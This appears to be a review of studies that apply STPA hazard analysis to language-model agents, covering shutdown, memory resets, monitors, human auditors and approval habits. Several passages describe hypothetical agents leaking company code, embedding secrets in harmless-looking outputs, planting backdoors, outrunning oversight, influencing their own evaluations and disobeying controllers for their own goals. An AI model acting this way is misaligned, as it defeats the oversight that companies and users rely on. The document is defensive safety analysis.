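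*Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes a second worked case that comes closer to command than its drafting tool does. In this case, an assistant reviews proposed changes to a program, flags security flaws, suggests repairs and controls whether a change can be merged into the code. The paper lists five controllers: a language model, a set of automatic checkers, a layer that reconciles the answers of several models, a gate that admits or blocks changes, and a human maintainer. The gate issues the actual command, but the model's verdict can affect the code through it.

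Two Claude models carried out the STPA. They derived, among other things, that the system must treat code changes from outside contributors as untrusted data, and that any change to the model's version or settings needs an audited approval. The description had mentioned neither. The evaluation then used a keyword search to check the text for eight themes of this kind and found all of them. This shows that the models raised these subjects, but not that the unsafe control actions they identified were correct or complete.

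In the same study, the number of UCAs varied even though the system being analysed stayed the same, so a longer list does not mean a more dangerous agent. The study's program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and the language model must fill each slot or mark it as not applicable. This prevents skipped combinations, a protection the calendar study lacks. But when GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini ran the program on its own design and only the standing instructions changed, the total ranged from 96 to 144. With no standing instructions, three runs averaged 143 with a standard deviation of 26.

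### What the lists have in common

In all of these cases, the typical unsafe command is valid and the tool executes it as designed. The calendar service sends the revealing email, the drone flies to the ambiguous signal, and a shell (a program that runs typed commands) will run an instruction that goes beyond the task, which is one of the unsafe commands Carlucci and colleagues list for their coding agent. The danger comes from the command's content, its timing, or its combination with other commands, so checking each call's format or the agent's permission to use the tool would not catch it.

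Missing commands receive less attention than harmful ones. An agent that leaks a file is easier to picture than one that does nothing about a clash, and guards at the tool boundary also tend to miss omissions because they react to calls. STPA's first type of unsafe control action, failing to give a needed command, corrects for this, but only when analysts consider it for every command.

The hazards depend mainly on the tools. An agent with a calendar and an email account can embarrass its user or make people miss a meeting, and one with drones can injure somebody. Treating the model as the controller brings its commands into the analysis but does not determine how much harm they can do. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because neither the calendar study nor the drone study includes a full UCA table.

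## What hazards appear when people and software govern the model?

An analyst who treats the model as a governed process examines the commands that restrict, change, check or stop it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* gives the most detailed published example for an agent. Its research agent writes programs and runs experiments for a developer, reads and writes files in a local code store, and browses the web. The AI company does not know whether it can trust the agent, which might leak the company's code.

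The scenario comes from a 2025 paper by Korbak and co-workers, which sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper is part of research on AI control, where "control" means only safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model tries to deceive its developers.

### Stopping, resetting and checking an agent

The analysis lists 14 entities. Four are people or teams: the user, a human auditor, a blue team that maintains the safeguards and a red team that attacks them in tests. Four are models: the agent, a weaker monitor that the company trusts, a second monitor that is a copy of the agent, and a trusted editor that can rewrite suspicious code. The other six are the scaffold, an automated code review, a periodic evaluator that tests the monitors and the auditor, the file store, the deployment environment that contains several of these parts, and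 the internet. The internet is outside the system boundary, and the red team finishes its work before the period the analysis covers.

All six losses are the company's: lost intellectual property, lower research productivity, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal violations and loss of operational capacity. The analyst notes that a full analysis could add the losses of others, such as harm to national security. There are 18 hazards, of which the paper prints four. The commands have numbers up to at least 24, and the paper works through these four:

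| Command | Unsafe case that the analyst examines | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| The blue team shuts the deployment down | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak | Commercial pressure; staff without authority; a belief that closer monitoring is enough |
| The scaffold resets the agent's memory | The reset does not work, so information persists | A software bug; too little testing; no check that the reset worked |
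| The scaffold asks the human auditor to check a suspicious solution | The auditor approves a harmful solution | Designers assumed that the auditor's judgement was reliable; nobody checks it |
| The agent requests data from the file store | The agent uses the store for something other than its task | Designers assumed legitimate use; the review does not check whether a request fits the task |

In the first three rows, people or software act on the agent or check its work. In the fourth, the agent is a tool controller because it issues the command.

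The shutdown case has the most organisational causes. The blue team has accurate feedback and detects the attempted leak, but it lets the agent continue under closer monitoring because the company wants to finish high-priority research. Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak relative to the harm from a delay, and security staff cannot enforce the shutdown protocol when research leaders resist. The leak succeeds, and the company sets a precedent for overriding its own rules.

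Those research leaders are not among the 14 entities. The blue team holds the shutdown command in the diagram, but the scenario depends on someone else being able to block it. An analyst could repeat the method with the leaders as a controller and ask when their decision to continue is unsafe.

In the reset case, the scaffold sends the command, but a bug stops it from working. The scaffold gets no feedback on whether the agent's memory is empty, so its process model wrongly shows the agent as having no memory of earlier tasks. The analyst lists this as a command that the scaffold did not provide, but the scaffold did provide it. The handbook puts safe commands that have no effect in the fourth step. The audit case has a similar problem, because the scaffold is right to request the audit and the error is in the auditor's answer, which is feedback.

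These misplaced entries matter little here because the analyst looks for causes in both cases, but they would distort a count of unsafe commands by type. They also show that an agent's controller can give the right command at the right time and still fail to control the agent.

The full table's four rows contain 15 unsafe control actions, and several involve too much control. For example, the blue team shuts down the deployment when nothing has leaked or keeps it shut down too long, and the scaffold resets the memory while the agent is partway through a complex solution. These errors reduce research productivity, which is one of the six losses, but the four printed hazards are all about leaks and security breaches. The table gives hazard numbers only for the four unsafe cases that the analyst examines, so a reader cannot tell which hazard a needless shutdown leads to.

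The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is one comparison with the safety case by Korbak and co-workers, a sketch that did not aim to be exhaustive. The analyst accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and says that the four examples show a range of causes, not necessarily the most important ones.

### Hazards worded as acts of the agent

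The four printed hazards all have the agent as their subject. The paper quotes the handbook's rule that a hazard is a system state, but then lists things that one component does. It is easy to reword them, and the reworded versions cover more:

| Printed hazard | The same danger as a system state | What else the state covers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent transmits sensitive data to external entities | Outsiders can reach sensitive code | A developer pastes code into a public website |
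| The agent creates unauthorised communication channels | An unauthorised channel connects the company's systems to the outside | An engineer opens a channel for a test and forgets it |
| The agent embeds sensitive data in seemingly benign outputs | Output that the company releases contains sensitive data | An employee quotes secret code in a report |
| The agent installs or creates backdoors in code or systems | The company's code contains a backdoor | An employee plants one |

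Under the original wording, a command that exposes the code by another route could not be linked to any hazard. For example, if the trusted monitor stores the code it checks on a badly protected server, the agent has done nothing wrong and none of the four hazards covers the exposure.

The narrow wording is partly deliberate, because the analysis covers only leaks by the agent. The analysis also assumes that a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how, already exists, and it takes its hazards from there. Threat models naturally name an adversary. But the wording makes the agent the source of harm from the start and everyone else a guard against it, so the analyst is less likely to notice harm caused by the safeguards.

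### Changing the model

Hong and colleagues examined how data scientists change the hiking assistant's model or prompt. The assistant runs inside ChatGPT and, as far as the researchers know, only its standing instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards restrain it. Because there were so few controllers to analyse, they used STPA to design new ones.

They began by listing 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses. They derived 145 losses from the stakeholders' values, and then 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and helped them find 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each. They examined three hazards in more detail, which were poor personalisation, no central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They drew the control structure only after these steps, so it shows a planned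 system rather than a running one.

To find unsafe control actions, they checked each command against six questions. Could it break a constraint if it were:

1. absent
2. incorrect
3. mistimed
4. in the wrong sequence
5. prolonged
6. stopped early?

These questions mostly split the handbook's four types into smaller parts, but the second question is narrower than the handbook's "given" type. A correct command can still be dangerous in its context, as when a flawless upgrade takes the assistant offline while hikers are using it to find a way down a mountain. An analyst who looks only for incorrect commands could miss this hazard.

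Hong and colleagues list two unsafe control actions for the data scientists. The first is a premature change, such as an upgrade without thorough analysis, which could destabilise the service. They suggest this happens because the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the trail service. The second is a delayed change, which leads to poor performance and frustrated users. They suggest causes such as too much data, inadequate tools and mental strain.

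Both entries are vague by the handbook's standard. In the first, "without thorough analysis" describes how the data scientists decided, which is a cause rather than a context, and the second gives no context. A stricter version of the first might read "The data scientists switch to a new model while the trail service still expects requests in the old format." An engineer could test for that mismatch before each upgrade.

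The exercise still changed their design. They had planned a monitoring dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly, notice problems and stay attentive after many false alarms. They therefore proposed automatic alerts, a process for tracking and removing false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the need for these additions, which concern people's duties.

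The results do not show how good GPT-4o is at hazard analysis, because Hong and colleagues' position paper reports no comparison with people working unaided. They say that developers still had to judge which suggestions were relevant, and they warn that developers without safety training may produce a superficial analysis. The analysis also depended on which hazards they chose. They pursued three of the 50, which did not include the hazard that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, although this could lead to injury.

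A small change to a model can also have large effects. Barrett and colleagues give the example of adding a keyword to the prompt of an agent that flags suspicious messages. The agent may then flag far too many messages or become less accurate overall, and its controllers cannot easily predict which changes will do this. Their own commands can therefore make their knowledge of the model outdated.

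STPA's theory already covered the hazards of a changing process, so *From Silos to Systems* goes too far in treating changes in a model's capabilities, whether from retraining, updates or wider use, as a class of loss scenario unique to AI. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's observation that control systems often degrade over time, for example when a human controller's mental model no longer matches a process that has changed. Language models may make this problem more frequent and harder to detect.

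### What can go wrong with a human controller

Barrett and colleagues provide a table of causes for people who oversee a process that contains an AI. Analysts replace the placeholder in its hazard column, "System safety constraint X not met", with a hazard from their own system. The table lists possible causes as prompts for the third and fourth steps of STPA. It helps people who run a particular system trace a hazard to its causes, and it helps regulators see what hazards a characteristic of AI, such as deception, could lead to.

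The causes are grouped by the parts of a control loop. The actuator is whatever carries a command to the process, and the sensor is whatever returns feedback to the controller. The examples come from the worked example, the chat monitor.

| Part of the loop | General causes | Example from the chat monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Constraints are missing, inadequate, too slow or dropped too early; the controller depends on the AI | Staff keep using the agent despite its errors and do not correct it |
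| Process model | The controller misjudges the AI's goals or capabilities, or misses a change | Staff do not notice that suspects have adopted new coded language |
| Controlled process | The AI does not carry out a command, or only partly carries it out | The agent puts privacy, which its training emphasised, above flagging threats |
| Actuator and sensor | Commands arrive late or fail to take effect; feedback is wrong or missing | New monitoring settings wait for tests and approval while threats go undetected |

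Many of the causes in the first row arise above the controller in the control structure. Regulators may have set no constraints because AI develops faster than regulation, or because governments and companies disagree about acceptable risk. When constraints exist, people may drop them after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for proof that the constraints were unnecessary. Dependence on the AI can be economic, operational, political or personal. For example, managers who have staked their reputations on a system may resist evidence that they should shut it down.

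Another hazard arises when an AI acts faster than a person can respond, because the person then has to predict what it will do, and predictions about a complex system are often poor.

The process-model causes are false beliefs that the controller holds about the AI model. Training may have rewarded something slightly different from what the designers wanted, or the model may have learned another goal even though the reward was right. The model might also behave well in tests and differently in use. The controller can also overestimate the model's ability and rely on it for a task it cannot do, or underestimate it and build safeguards for a weaker system.

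Barrett and colleagues list four reasons why an AI might not carry out a command when it is the controlled process. It may understand the system's objectives better than the controller does, pursue only some of them, rank them differently, or have other goals entirely. These reasons are more speculative than the causes in the first row. Complacency and commercial pressure have contributed to many accidents without AI, but Barrett and colleagues offer no incident or experiment in which an AI refused a command for any of the four reasons. They also leave open whether the framework can apply to AI far more capable than today's.

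They add that several weaknesses can build up before a triggering event combines with them to cause an accident. Investigators who fix only the trigger leave those weaknesses in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of each change to the system, which can reveal a weakened control loop before an accident does.

### The chat monitor

In the worked case, an intelligence agency uses a legal intercept to read the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent with access to news and intelligence data flags possible bomb threats to an intelligence officer. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with threat information from other sources. They can update the agent, adjust its sensitivity to particular terms, or have someone screen the flags before the agency acts.

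People act as controller, actuator and sensor in this loop. The officer who receives the flags is part of the controlled process with the agent. Because the officer isn't modeled as a controller, the analysis includes no unsafe control action for an officer who ignores a real threat the agent has flagged.

Barrett and colleagues list an unsafe control action of each type:

- The human controller does not withdraw or modify an inadequate agent.
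- The controller updates the agent unnecessarily and causes errors elsewhere.
- The controller withdraws or modifies the agent too late.
- The controller believes that a withdrawn agent is safe and puts it back into use.

The last entry is about duration because the controller ends the withdrawal too early. The entry also includes a belief, which the handbook would leave for the fourth step.

In some scenarios, a controller corrects an agent that is already right. Suppose the controller orders the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent leaves many of them unflagged because flagging them all would produce more false alarms than the officers could handle. A staff member finds the unflagged messages in a sample and forces the agent to comply. The feedback was accurate and the correction worked, but the officers are now overloaded with false alarms, so the agency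 is more likely to miss a bomb.

This depends on the agent being right, and the staff may be unable to tell whether it is. From a sample, they can learn only whether the agent followed the rule. The better test is whether the flags match threats that the agency learns about from other sources. The control structure already includes this feedback, but it arrives only after another source reveals a threat.

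The case has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, the state in which a bombing threat goes unidentified. Neither covers people whom the agent wrongly flags, although the system's goals include limiting false positives and one row of the final table mentions "people impacted by false alarms". The analysis also leaves out the privacy of people whose messages the agency reads, so the agent's concern for privacy appears only as a cause of missed threats.

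Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply and report that many rows of the general table fitted the case. They wrote the table and invented the case, so the fit shows only that the two are compatible. A test by another team on a working system would be stronger evidence.

### Filters around an image generator

*From Silos to Systems* looked at some of the same problems before analysts turned to agents. It covers three systems. One warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and another sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third generates images from text, and a filmmaker in the study uses it to plan a video for a client. Only the third is built on a large generative model, and it is neither a language model nor an agent.

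The paper labels the image model inconsistently. For the stage where a company combines the model with prompt and image filters, the main text calls it a controlled process, but the supplement lists it among the "automated controllers". Both labels can be correct, but most of the unsafe commands that the supplement describes for this stage come from two teams, one responsible for ethical requirements and one for the product. In practice, then, the analysis treats the model as governed.

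The supplement lists 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the models and 9 in the filmmaker's use of the result. Many concern coordination. The ethics team has too many reviews to complete, so its filter requirements arrive late and the product team launches with old ones. A filter set for one purpose remains in place for another. In one case the product team gets no feedback from the classifier that checks finished images, so it cannot tell that its settings are wrong.

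The analysis also covers excessive restriction. Its losses include creativity, diversity and accessibility, and one of its hazards is "System cannot generate an image". A filter that blocks a legitimate prompt therefore leads to a listed hazard, as does one that lets a harmful image through. The lead author drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, which included artists who use such tools, so people harmed by strict filters had input into what counted as a loss.

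The paper argues that an AI component's role depends on its context. For example, the sepsis warning acts as a controller when a hospital requires doctors to follow it, even if its designers meant it only as advice. Analysts who follow PHASE, the paper's guideline for AI systems, allow for such changes of role when they draw the diagram.

None of the later analyses of governed models applies PHASE, and not all of them cite this work. Hong and colleagues list it among several earlier uses of safety engineering. They also start from stakeholders' values and look beyond physical harm, but they do not credit the paper for that approach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites it only briefly, and Barrett and colleagues do not cite it. The paper has changed since October 2024, and its current version cites a document from August 2025, so some of its advice may not have existed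 when the first two of these studies came out.

### Late commands and outdated knowledge

In these four studies, people often fail to act in time. The blue team delays a shutdown, data scientists leave a poor model in place, intelligence staff do not withdraw a failing monitor, and an ethics team sends its requirements after the product team needs them. Late and missing commands are the more common danger when people govern the model, but they are easy to overlook when the model commands tools.

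Most of the explanations are organisational. Staff lack time or authority, commercial goals outweigh the rules, or nobody is responsible for reading the feedback. These causes would apply to almost any software a company manages. Language models add the problem of outdated knowledge, because the governed process changes with each new version or prompt.

The systems range from hiking advice to counter-terrorism, which suggests that the role itself accounts for some of the similarity. But every study used some form of the same checklist, which covers whether each command could come too late. The studies are also not fully independent, since Barrett and colleagues thank the analyst of the research agent for sharing his experience with STPA.

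Whether excessive control counts as a hazard depends on which losses a study lists. All four studies include unnecessary or excessive commands, such as a needless shutdown or an overly strict filter. The image study clearly links these commands to its hazards because its losses include those of the system's users. The chat study lists only a bombing as a loss, so false alarms are almost absent from its results. Any study of a command to stop an agent, including Carlucci and colleagues' coding-agent analysis with its kill command, could have the same gap if its losses omit the harm of stopping an agent that people need.

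## What hazards appear when the model only advises a person?

When a model only advises, the person it advises issues the command, so the unsafe control actions (UCAs) are that person's. In the advisory form of the shop's refund agent, the model reads the order record and the shop's rules and writes a recommendation. A clerk reads it and either tells the payment system to return the money or does not.

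In the diagram, the clerk is above the payment system, and the refund command runs down between them. The model's recommendation is an input to the clerk. The parts that describe what the clerk controls, such as that the shop has already refunded this order, are feedback. The handbook would treat parts that come from elsewhere, such as a rule of consumer law, as other information and draw their arrow sideways. One recommendation often contains both. Both change the clerk's process model, though neither gives the language model authority over the payment.

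The analyst also needs to know whether an arrow runs directly from the order record to the clerk. A clerk who can open the record can catch a wrong recommendation. Without that arrow, the clerk learns about the order only through the model, and the first sign of an error may be a customer's complaint.

### Unsafe commands that start with advice

Two hazards are enough for an illustration:

- H-1: A customer has money from the shop that they are not entitled to.
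- H-2: The legal deadline has passed and a customer is still without a refund that the shop owes.

| What the clerk does with the advice | Unsafe control action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong advice | The clerk issues a refund for an order that the shop has already refunded (H-1) | Given |
| Rejects right advice | The clerk does not issue a refund when the goods arrived broken (H-2) | Not given |
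| Waits for advice | The clerk issues a refund that the shop owes after the deadline (H-2) | Too late |
| No longer checks | The clerk stops reading the order record before reaching an earlier refund (H-1) | Stopped too soon |

The middle column leaves out the advice because a UCA's context has to be the actual state of the system. The shop had already refunded the order, whatever the model wrote. Wrong advice belongs in the fourth step as one possible explanation. The clerk might instead have misread a correct recommendation, or paid the refund without waiting for one.

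The last row is debatable. Reading a record sends nothing to the payment system, so a strict analyst would treat a skipped check as a cause of the problem in the first row. An analyst who draws the check as a command gives it its own row and has to ask when it could be missing, late or cut short.

### What the person believes

Megan France (2017) extended STPA to human controllers in research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using her method ask how the person chose the command, what they believed at the time and how they came to believe it. They divide the person's process model into beliefs about the current state of the process, how the process behaves and the surroundings.

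Each kind suggests a different cause for the clerk's duplicate refund. The clerk may believe that the shop has not yet refunded this order, that the payment system rejects duplicates anyway, or that the model is reliable on orders like this one. The third belief is specific to the advisor role, because the clerk needs a mental model of the advisor as well as of the order. It may come from a hundred routine orders on which the recommendation was right, but those orders are poor evidence about an unusual one.

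Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, extends France's work to the managers and organisations above the operator. She provides templates of typical scenarios for analysts without training in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape a design. Being human has not proved enough to spot human-factors flaws, she writes, though engineers often assume it is. Her case study covers laboratory tests sold over the counter in the United States, so it does not show how well the templates work for advice from a language model.

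### A question-answering system and a diagnosis system

Few studies apply STPA to a language model that advises a person who makes the decision. Five searches found one besides the study of the drafting tool. Three were of the preprint server arXiv and covered advisors in general, clinical assistants, and assistants for air traffic controllers, pilots, maintenance staff and drivers. The other two, of PubMed and the web, covered only clinical assistants. The searches did not cover talks at MIT's STAMP workshops, where there may be other studies.

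In the closest clinical work on language models, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) assess generated clinical summaries with Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis rather than STPA. Their method starts from the ways a component or process can fail.

The one study is a set of slides, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024). It analyses a proposed system that answers military planners' questions about orders more than 100 pages long. One component turns text into numbers, another uses them to find relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. The slides predate the seven analyses compared earlier and bring the total to eight. Schulker also co-wrote the drone exercise.

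He lists 17 unsafe control actions, and 16 of them belong to software. For example, the retrieval component supplies irrelevant records, or the model gives a false answer or answers too late. The only one that belongs to a person is "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs".

In the slides, the example loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer. Under the handbook's definitions, the planning decision is a command, the wrong answer is faulty feedback, and the losses would be deaths or a failed mission. If the planner is the controller, an entry might read "The planner sends a convoy along a route that a later order has closed." Schulker's list has no entry for a planner who rejects a correct answer or delays an order while waiting for an answer.

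His list suits its purpose of helping developers choose tests for each component. He compared the UCAs with the kinds of measurement available for language models and found that some of those measurements were unrelated to the losses. He also found nothing in the research literature to help measure risks to cyber and information security.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) looks much more closely at the person. In the system it describes, an image classifier judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. In the prototype, a language model only writes a summary and suggests next steps. The doctor issues three of the five commands analysed: asking for clarification, verifying the diagnosis and deciding.

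They found 12 UCAs and 22 loss scenarios. In some of the UCAs, the doctor does not review an output properly, relies on it without checking the reasoning (what they call automation bias), or disregards the system's recommendations altogether (algorithm aversion). They also list automation bias and algorithm aversion as hazards, which makes part of the analysis circular, because ignoring the system leads to the hazard of ignoring the system. A hazard in the handbook's sense would be a state such as "A patient with melanoma is without treatment", which would show when over-reliance does harm.

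Their main remedy is a score that shows the doctor how far different explanations of the same diagnosis agree. They tested it on 40 images. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.01. They treat 0.4 or less as low agreement, a sign that the doctor should look again. In their example, the classifier confidently labels a harmless mole as melanoma, and a score of 0.363 prompts a second look.

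That score is low by their threshold but well above the average for the test images. Most of the 40 images must have scored below 0.4, so a warning based on this measure would appear for nearly every patient, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. Two other methods, which compare concepts rather than regions, agreed more often (0.70 on average), so a score based on them might be more selective.

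No doctors took part in the tests. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may read the language model's short summary and skip the explanations behind it. An explanation can also lead readers to settle on a judgement too early, as it can for people who review code. Hagiwara and colleagues do not list the language model as a controller, so their analysis does not cover what happens when its summary is wrong.

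### The drafting tool as five controllers

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* does the reverse and makes the source of the advice a controller. Its tool drafts losses, hazards, UCAs and safety constraints for an engineer. There are five controllers:

- the language model
- a validator layer, which runs eight automatic checks on the draft
- a voting harness, which compares drafts from several models
- an export gate, which holds back the PDF and email versions while errors remain
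- an on-call engineer

Together they have six control actions: generating the analysis, flagging errors, reporting disagreement between models, overriding the gate, taking in an outside description of a system, and distributing the report.

The hazards mostly concern records and procedure. For example, a call to the model may go unlogged, two documents may come from different model versions without anyone noticing, or the tool's standing instructions may change between runs. The harness may report total disagreement because the models labeled the same items differently. Someone may email the report before errors are resolved, or a tampered description may distort the analysis. In the handbook's terms, most of these are unsafe commands or causes rather than hazards. An unlogged call, for instance, does no harm until someone needs to trace an error.

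Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the tool produced 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 UCAs. The program creates four slots per command, so 156 slots correspond to 39 commands, far more than the six in the paper's account. The model marked none of the slots as not applicable, although the duration type applies only to commands that continue over time. For the same tool, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224 UCAs and GPT-4o produced 48. The total therefore depends on the model as well as its standing instructions.

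Some evidence supports the keyword search for eight safety themes. It found almost none of them in analyses of a braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, so length alone does not trigger it. But when GPT-4o judged the same analyses of the tool, its verdicts agreed only moderately with the search results (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

A separate test used 20 requests written to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. With 21 principles for writing analyses in its instructions, the tool's average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight principles derived from the STPA made no measurable difference. The paper reasonably attributes this to single requests not exercising logs or export gates, but there is still no evidence that those eight principles prevent harm. No practising safety engineer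 has scored the analyses, and the paper calls this the most important validation still missing.

The paper's six control actions leave out the one its design relies on most, the engineer's decision to accept or reject a drafted hazard. The engineer is supposed to supply the judgement, and can revise the draft after every step in an interactive mode. But none of the paper's unsafe control actions (UCAs) covers an engineer who accepts a list that lacks a fatal hazard. The people who could die are users of the aircraft or pump under analysis, who are outside the diagram. The tool could log every call, record every version and pass every check while that hazard was still missing.

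Its checks also mainly cover form, such as vague wording, missing links and unverified standards, so an engineer could mistake a clean result for evidence that the content is right. If the engineer is the controller, this would be a standard process-model error.

STPA's fourth step starts from commands, so it can compensate for a misdrawn arrow only if the person's command is in the diagram. Here the diagram omits the engineer's acceptance, and the tool's output has no loss scenarios. Giving the model its own box was still useful because it led the analysts to unlogged calls and changing versions, which an analysis of the engineer alone might mention only as "bad advice". An analyst could keep that box and add the engineer's decision above it.

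### Approval without reading

Suppose the clerk clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it. The arrows still describe authority correctly, since the clerk can refuse and no money moves without the click. But the clerk no longer meets one of Ashby's four conditions for control, finding out the state of the system, so the clerk's process model contains nothing about this order.

*From Silos to Systems* treats the sepsis warning as feedback unless the hospital requires doctors to follow it. That rule does not settle this case, because the clerk always agrees even though nobody requires it.

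The hazard analysis depends on whose choice determines the payment. If an analyst finds that the clerk habitually approves refunds without reading them, the analyst should therefore draw a second diagram, with the model as a tool controller and the clerk as a person who could stop it, and apply the third step to the model's refund decisions. The first diagram remains useful as the intended design. People can also start approving confirmation prompts, such as those planned for the calendar agent, without reading them.

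Approval records can show which diagram applies. Suppose one in ten of the UCAs a language model drafts is wrong. An engineer who approved 50 of them unread would add about five false entries to the analysis. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 drafts are correct is about one in 200, so a reviewer who rejected none of them probably isn't reading them or can't recognise the errors. Error rates differ between models and tasks, so an organisation would have to measure its own, for instance by adding deliberately wrong proposals. Even a careful reader may not notice what the model left out.

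The diagram also affects who gets the blame. Harrington describes a nurse in Tennessee who gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. The medicine cabinet had been through a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but the unit was short of staff and the nurse was working outside their usual department. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers who had created those conditions did not face the same scrutiny. If the refund diagram stops at the clerk, the analysis can end with "the clerk did not read". If the diagram includes the manager, the third step also covers the manager's commands, and one entry might be "The manager sets a target of 60 approvals an hour when reading one order takes five minutes."

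## What does an analysis find when the model is both controller and controlled process?

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent that takes commands from people and gives commands to a company's codebase. They applied the third step of STPA to both kinds of command, using the same lists of losses and hazards, so differences between the two sets of results cannot come from a different system or team, as they can when comparing studies. Barrett and colleagues and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* allow less comparison between the two roles because they examine few or none of the agent's own commands.

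### A company built from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues model a generic frontier AI company. They base its safeguards on public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's description of how it monitors its coding agents, and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They list the sources behind each assumption and do not claim that any company has every safeguard.

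The imagined company is fairly careful. Staff review the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, and they approve most commands outside a permitted list. Some agents run in sandboxes (restricted environments). Other AI models read the agents' logs and escalate suspicious cases, and people examine a few of them. Human review has little capacity. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic's reviewers get through roughly 30 summaries a week, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes before human review.

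The STPA diagram leaves most of these safeguards out. It has three controllers (a software engineer, a safety and security oversight team, and the coding agent) above one final process, the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues chose this level of detail deliberately, because a diagram with every monitor and checkpoint would be too dense for an exploratory study. They analyse seven commands:

| Command | Given by | UCAs | One of them |
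|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent | Engineer | 4 | Does not kill it when it has stopped responding to chat |
| Chat commands | Engineer | 4 | Gives a command before the agent has finished processing |
| Change permissions | Engineer | 3 | Changes them after the agent has completed the task |
| Kill the agent | Safety team | 3 | Kills it after it has produced harmful output |
| Replace the output with a trusted model's | Safety team | 2 | Replaces output that was normal |
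| Write code | Agent | 4 | Writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| Run shell commands | Agent | 2 | Runs commands beyond its task |

Carlucci and colleagues also count the engineer as a controlled process, but none of the seven commands goes to the engineer. In the analysis, the safety team can kill the agent but has no command for telling an engineer to stop approving the agent's actions without reading them.

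In another part of the paper, they describe the same company with 15 controllers, using Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a way of searching a written description of an organisation for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Six of the controllers are people, four are infrastructure such as the sandbox, and five are AI systems such as monitors and an automated code reviewer. The coding agent appears only as a controlled process, in three settings: ordinary coding, long autonomous runs, and research in which several agents work in parallel. They therefore gave the agent one role in this model and two in the other.

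The STECA results also suggest that the STPA diagram shows clearer control over the model than the public record does. The STECA analysis found a named executive role that can authorise the model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but no named role that can pause or restrict its use. In the STPA diagram, two controllers can each kill the agent.

### Losses and hazards

All six losses belong to the company:

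- L-1: intellectual property or other proprietary information
- L-2: the integrity of its ethical standards or safety policies
- L-3: its reputation
- L-4: revenue or shareholder value
- L-5: compliance with regulation, or legal standing
- L-6: human control over its infrastructure or codebase

Carlucci and colleagues focus on L-1 and L-6. They treat deaths, or a loss of control over critical infrastructure, as losses to society, a higher-level stakeholder. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary. L-6 is the most distinctive of the six losses for an agent that can write to a codebase.

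The analysts then list eight hazards. The table shows how many UCAs they link to each one, separated by who gives the command. Most UCAs are linked to several hazards, so the columns add up to more than the number of UCAs.

| Hazard | Human commands (16 UCAs) | Agent's commands (6 UCAs) |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The AI has permissions that its task does not require | 9 | 2 |
| H-2: AI output goes into use without effective independent checks | 9 | 4 |
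| H-3: Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before people see it | 3 | 0 |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | 14 | 4 |
| H-5: The AI has a task beyond what the company has validated it for | 7 | 4 |
| H-6: The AI works faster than oversight can detect and intervene | 0 | 2 |
| H-7: The AI has influenced the criteria, tools or data used to evaluate it | 0 | 1 |
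| H-8: Dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown | 4 | 2 |

The human commands have 16 UCAs and the agent's have 6, almost entirely because there are five human commands and only two agent commands. The averages per command are close, at 3.2 and 3. Each command has exactly one entry for "not given", one for "given" and none for duration, so only the number of timing entries varies.

Some of the empty cells are hard to justify. The entries for writing code include an agent that continues after the engineer has told it to stop. The timing cell for shell commands is blank, although an agent could just as easily run a command after a stop order. Permissions last until someone changes them, so the duration type could apply to an engineer who grants temporary access and leaves it in place too long. The table covers part of that danger under "not given".

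### Role or coding?

Three hazards appear on only one side of the table, but the links that place them there are weak. The table links poorly filtered monitoring only to people's commands. It links the other two hazards, the agent outrunning its overseers and corrupting its own evaluation, only to the agent's commands. If this division held, it would be an important effect of the model's role.

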